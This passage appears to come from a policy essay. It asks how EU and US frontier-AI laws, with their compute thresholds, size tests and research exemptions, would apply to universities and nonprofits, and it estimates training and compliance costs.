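The vague wording that might help a company can also exclude scientists. Michèle Finck, a law professor at the University of Tübingen, wrote a 2025 article on what she called the "lost research exemption". According to the university's summary, she found the exemptions ambiguous and hard to apply, which leaves researchers unsure whether the Act covers their work, and called for clearer guidance. Bizzaro and Napolitano consider the line between commercial and non-commercial research outdated, and expect the paperwork to burden small research centers without compliance staff the most.

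Even researchers who are clearly exempt may feel pressure to comply. *„Privilegien“ bei der Erforschung maschinellen Lernens* (Kostov, 2026) attributes this pressure to the field's emphasis on putting results into practice and its trouble reproducing them. The pressure may arise because a company that wants to use an academic model commercially would prefer one that already meets the Act's requirements.

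These criticisms complicate the case against an exemption. Colonna worries that the wording lets too many developers escape, while Finck worries that it protects too few researchers. Meszaros and colleagues raise both concerns. A legislature could respond to both by defining research more clearly, but it would still have to decide how to treat work that is partly scientific and partly commercial.

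### Narrowing the clause

Defenders of an exemption can reply that better drafting would close most of these loopholes. Exempting only accredited institutions, for example, would exclude company laboratories, nonprofits that control businesses and state institutes that are universities only in name, but not a company that sponsors a real university. It would also exclude independent nonprofit laboratories and coalitions of researchers, unless the legislature named them individually, as New York did with Empire AI.

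Another way to limit the exemption is to cover only models that the institution never releases. This would avoid the problem of recalling published weights. If the law counted a private handover as a release, the institution also could not give the model to a sponsor and keep the exemption. The model could still be stolen, and if companies qualified for the exemption too, they could still use unreleased models internally.

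It would also exclude much useful work. Meszaros and colleagues point to nonprofit models for forecasting disease or responding to disasters, which are meant to be shared with governments and the public. They warn that if regulation discourages these projects, for-profit developers, mostly from outside the EU, may take their place. Scientists also publish models so that others can check their results. A 2026 position paper, *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, argues that the Act's obligations could apply to researchers far more often than they realize.

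A legislature could instead exempt only work in which no company holds commercial rights. This is the most direct way to address corporate sponsorship of university research, and it would also exclude companies' internal research and nonprofits that license models to their own subsidiaries. A state institute with no commercial aims would still qualify. Drafters would have to decide whether publishing weights under a license that allows commercial use counts as granting commercial rights. If it does, many open academic models would lose the exemption, but if it doesn't, a sponsor could download the model and use it commercially.

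A ban on commercial rights would also exclude many ordinary partnerships. Meszaros and colleagues report that some public funders require scientists to find a company partner before they will pay for a project, even one with no obvious application. They would require such projects to disclose more about their private partners, and they want a process for deciding when a system has moved from research into use.

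EU copyright law has a more targeted rule for its own research exception. A research organization can take corporate money, but it does not qualify if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to the results. A similar rule for AI models would allow ordinary sponsorship but exclude a laboratory if the company that controlled it got its models first. A university could still qualify if it gave early access to a sponsor that did not control it.

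An exemption that required accreditation, no release and no commercial rights would be hard to abuse, but it would do little for most universities. Under the three state laws, a university that did not release its model would already have no transparency report to publish, so the exemption would mainly spare it incident reports. Universities that met the size test would also be spared the heavier duties, so those best able to pay for compliance would gain the most.

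## Would a university or nonprofit cross the thresholds, and what would follow?

In 2025 universities and nonprofits came close to the EU's compute threshold but stayed far below the American one. The largest model in the table below is Apertus, which the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released in September 2025. Each compute estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

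| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training data | Training compute | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | ETH Zurich and EPFL | 70 billion | 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 63% | 6% |
| K2-V2 | MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi | 70 billion | 12 trillion tokens | 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 50% | 5% |
| Evo 2 | Arc Institute, a California nonprofit | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion letters of DNA | 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 22% | 2% |
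| OLMo 3 | Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit | 32 billion | About 6 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 12% | 1% |

The Apertus team would have needed about 16 times as much compute to reach the US threshold, but only 1.6 times as much to reach the EU's. These figures cover only the main training run, not any later refinement.

Evo 2 did pass one threshold, the lower figure of 10^23 FLOP that the 2023 executive order set for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Evo 2 was trained on genomes and used about 22 times that much compute. Arc released it in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. The order's reporting duty had applied only to "companies", but Arc could not have relied on that word with much confidence, because Nvidia helped build the model. As a precaution, Arc left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the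 training data, then published the weights. None of the current laws has a separate threshold for biology, and Evo 2 is too specialized to count as a general-purpose model.

The nonprofit model that came closest to posing a danger lawmakers had specifically named used far too little compute to reach today's thresholds, so an exemption would make no difference to it. This is awkward for both supporters and opponents of an exemption.

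### What it costs to reach a threshold

Nvidia's H100, a chip that many cloud companies rent out, performs about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Developers typically get about 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. At that speed, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours and 10^26 takes about 70 million.

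At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and 10^26 FLOP about $139 million. At $3, the totals are about $21 million and $208 million. Salaries, failed runs and preliminary experiments would be extra. Newer chips could lower the cost, as could 8-bit arithmetic, which can roughly double the speed. The laws count operations regardless of precision, so using 8-bit arithmetic would not reduce the FLOP total.

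A university could raise $14 million for an important project, but $139 million is more like the budget for a major scientific instrument. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to an Allen Institute project to build open models. That would barely pay for one run of 10^26 FLOP at $2 an hour, if the institute spent nothing on staff or any other model over the project's five years.

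For researchers who can use a public supercomputer, the main constraint is time rather than money. The Apertus team used Alps, a Swiss national machine with about 10,750 chips of the H100's generation. Under the same assumptions, the whole machine would reach 10^25 FLOP in less than a month but would need about nine months to reach 10^26. Because other scientists also use Alps, a government would have to put one language model ahead of nine months of their work.

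### How falling costs change the laws' reach

Suppose that a dollar buys 30% more computation each year, which is roughly how fast AI chips have improved in performance per dollar. Rental prices need not follow, since they can rise when chips are scarce, but the assumption gives a baseline. Starting from $2 an hour, the costs would change like this:

| | End of 2026 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
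| Cost of 10^25 FLOP | $14 million | $8 million | $5 million |
| Cost of 10^26 FLOP | $139 million | $82 million | $49 million |
| Compute that $100 million buys | 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP |

If a law's threshold depends only on compute, the law will cover more academic developers as costs fall. Apertus would have cost about $9 million at these prices. As prices fall, a team with the same budget would pass 10^25 FLOP in less than two years but would need more than ten years to pass 10^26. The EU's threshold is therefore already a practical concern for universities, while the US threshold will matter to them only if they get much larger budgets, as Li hoped they would.

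Companies will cross the thresholds more often. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, concludes that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. It adds that its projections are probably too low, because developers are less likely to document models far behind the frontier.

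SB 1047, by contrast, would have exempted larger runs as computing prices fell, because it also required a run to cost more than $100 million. On the assumptions above, a run of 10^26 FLOP would fall below that cost in early 2028, and by the end of 2030 a developer could use twice that much compute without being covered. At $3 an hour, the 10^26 FLOP run would not fall below $100 million until late 2029. With 8-bit arithmetic, it may already have done so.

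Marcus and Bengio's group were right that the $100 million test protected small developers, and that protection would have grown every year. But it would have grown for companies too, because a fixed dollar threshold exempts any model whose training cost falls below it, even if the model is as dangerous as the expensive ones that worried legislators.

### The pressure to lower the threshold

Meanwhile, the leading companies are getting better results from less compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He added that outsiders had typically overestimated the figures. The next day, backslashN noted in a forum post (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish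 had confirmed that the totals include reinforcement learning and other later training. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

This weakens the state laws, because developers do not have to provide a transparency report for a model below the laws' threshold, however capable it is. The obvious remedy is a lower threshold, which Anthropic (2026) had already proposed in its *Advanced AI Framework*. It suggested covering developers of models that need more than 10^25 FLOP, but only if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* repeats this test.

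In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has served as President Trump's AI adviser, objected to its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP no longer marks the frontier, since that much compute costs $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. But if the bill keeps the size test from Anthropic's June framework, a startup or university would also need very large AI revenue or spending before it had any obligations under the bill.

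American law could apply to the next Apertus if it set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP without a size test. California may be moving toward such a rule. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the November recommendations under a heading about standards for "all AI developers", but the text below it refers to "all AI companies". A university is a developer but not a company, so legislators will have to choose between the two words.

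The FRONTIER Act requires a Commerce Department official to review the compute threshold and the size tests at least every two years and decide whether to raise them. The official cannot lower them. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the official must aim for thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, yet the official could consider them only in deciding whether to raise it. This is reassuring for universities, since only Congress could lower the threshold enough to cover them, but it is a weakness in the bill if Kaplan's figures are typical of the industry.

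Anthropic's framework would instead have an agency review its criteria every year, with advice from academia among others, and suggests that a test of capabilities may eventually have to replace the compute figure. The leaked bill seems less flexible. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the bill would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

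Kaplan's article also discusses a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before later refinement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories use it to set shared limits on themselves. Because loss measures a result, it would reflect better algorithms, unlike a compute total. But it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, which is a growing part of what makes models useful and dangerous.

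*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute thresholds to detect models that deserve a closer look, for example by requiring developers to notify the government, and using evaluations to determine which precautions a model needs. On that view, a low threshold does little harm to a university if it only requires the university to notify the government.

### One university model under four laws

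A hypothetical private university in California has a teaching hospital and $6 billion in annual revenue. (Harvard, whose main teaching hospitals are separate organizations, had $6.5 billion in operating revenue in 2024.) Its researchers spend about $167 million training a general-purpose model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. They publish the weights and put a chatbot online, both free of charge.

Under SB 53, the university is a frontier developer because of the compute it used, and probably a large one because its revenue from tuition, grants and patient fees is far above $500 million. It would have to publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risk, what it does about the results and how it secures unreleased weights. Its transparency report would have to summarize those tests. It would also have to send the state regular summaries of the risks from its own use of the model,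 and give staff an anonymous way to report dangers. Each violation could cost up to $1 million. An independent nonprofit with $40 million in revenue could release an identical model and have only the basic duties that apply to every frontier developer.

The RAISE Act also applies because New Yorkers can use the chatbot, and a Californian university cannot use the Act's exemption. The university would need much the same framework, and would also have to provide a disclosure statement and pay fees.

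The FRONTIER Act would treat the same university much more lightly. Its revenue easily passes the $50 million test, but the act would cover it only if it had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, enough to train about six models of this size. The bill counts AI spending across the whole institution, including fine-tuning and evaluation, so other departments' projects would add to the total. Most universities would still stay well below $1 billion. Johns Hopkins, which spends more on research than any other American university, spends roughly $4 billion a year across all fields, so it would reach the threshold only if about a twelfth of that went to developing AI.

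That leaves the duties that the bill imposes on every frontier developer:

- Publish a transparency report, in machine-readable form, by the time the model is released. It covers much the same items as a small developer's report under the state laws. The bill also lists risk assessments, but only those made under a safety framework, which this university would not need to have.
- Report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and tell law enforcement within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
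- Make no knowingly false statements in the report. If the university redacts anything, it must explain why, keep the original for five years and send the department a full copy.
- Obey an emergency order to suspend work on the model.

The daily penalties are the harshest part. If the university published its report a week late, it could in theory owe $7 million.

In the EU, the model's training compute is 12 times the threshold for presuming systemic risk, and that threshold applies regardless of the developer's size. Unless the research exemption applies, the university must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold and meet all the duties for systemic-risk models. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission counted all the university's revenue as turnover, 3% would be $180 million, more than the model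 cost to train. The exemption would depend on whether giving away the weights and running a free chatbot counted as a commercial activity.

### The cost of complying

If the basic duties took one full-time employee at $200,000 a year, they would add about 0.1% to the $167 million training cost. That may be an overestimate, because academic teams already write most of what a transparency report requires when they publish technical papers about their models. If a large developer's duties cost $2 million a year for specialist staff, testing and an outside auditor, they would add about 1.2%.

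These are assumptions, but compliance would be a major part of the budget for a model this size only if they were wrong by a factor of ten. The argument that regulation would bankrupt academic AI is therefore weak at 10^26 FLOP but stronger at 10^25, where the same $2 million would be about 14% of the training cost.

It is also stronger when the computing is free. A consortium with nine months on a public supercomputer might have only a few million dollars in cash, and $2 million would pay for most of its researchers. A law could let the public body that provides the machine also provide the compliance staff, as universities already do for experiments on human subjects. That would cost the state little compared with the computer.

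### Size tests as a substitute for exemptions

A size test is easier to apply than a research exemption because nobody has to decide what counts as research. A regulator can check a developer's revenue and spending in its accounts. Under a test based only on size, the company in the previous section that sponsors a university's model gains nothing from the academic label, though it could still benefit from the university's small AI budget. A nonprofit laboratory without accreditation gets the same relief as a university.

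Total revenue is a poor measure for universities, since a university hospital's income has no bearing on how dangerous a model is or how many safety engineers the computer science department can hire. It can also misclassify charities, because nonprofits usually report donations as revenue. A small laboratory that received a single gift of $600 million might be classified as a large frontier developer the following year.

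A total-revenue test also misses some companies. Safe Superintelligence, a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. If it trained a frontier model, it would count as small under all three state laws. The FRONTIER Act would also exempt it, however much it spent, because a developer must meet both a revenue test and a spending test to be covered. Anthropic's framework requires only one of the two, so it would cover a company that spent more than $1 billion a year on AI even if the company had no revenue. The framework also counts only revenue from AI, so a university's tuition and patient fees would not count.

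Anthropic's test is the better way to separate universities from large AI companies, but its framework imposes duties only on developers that meet the test. The imaginary university would therefore owe nothing, not even a report if someone stole an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act is better on this point because its basic duties apply to everyone above the compute threshold. A legislature could combine the two by requiring transparency and incident reports from all frontier developers, and frameworks and audits only from those with large AI revenue or spending. Universities would get most of what they want from an exemption, and the public would still learn of the model's existence and any reported incidents.

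The main objection, which opponents also make to exemptions, is that the risk comes from the model and not from its developer. A transparency report listing a dangerous model's languages and release date would not stop anyone from misusing it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are a partial answer, but they come too late once people have downloaded the weights. A more direct answer would be to require every developer above the threshold to test for the most serious dangers before releasing weights, and to have a government laboratory run the tests for those that cannot afford them.
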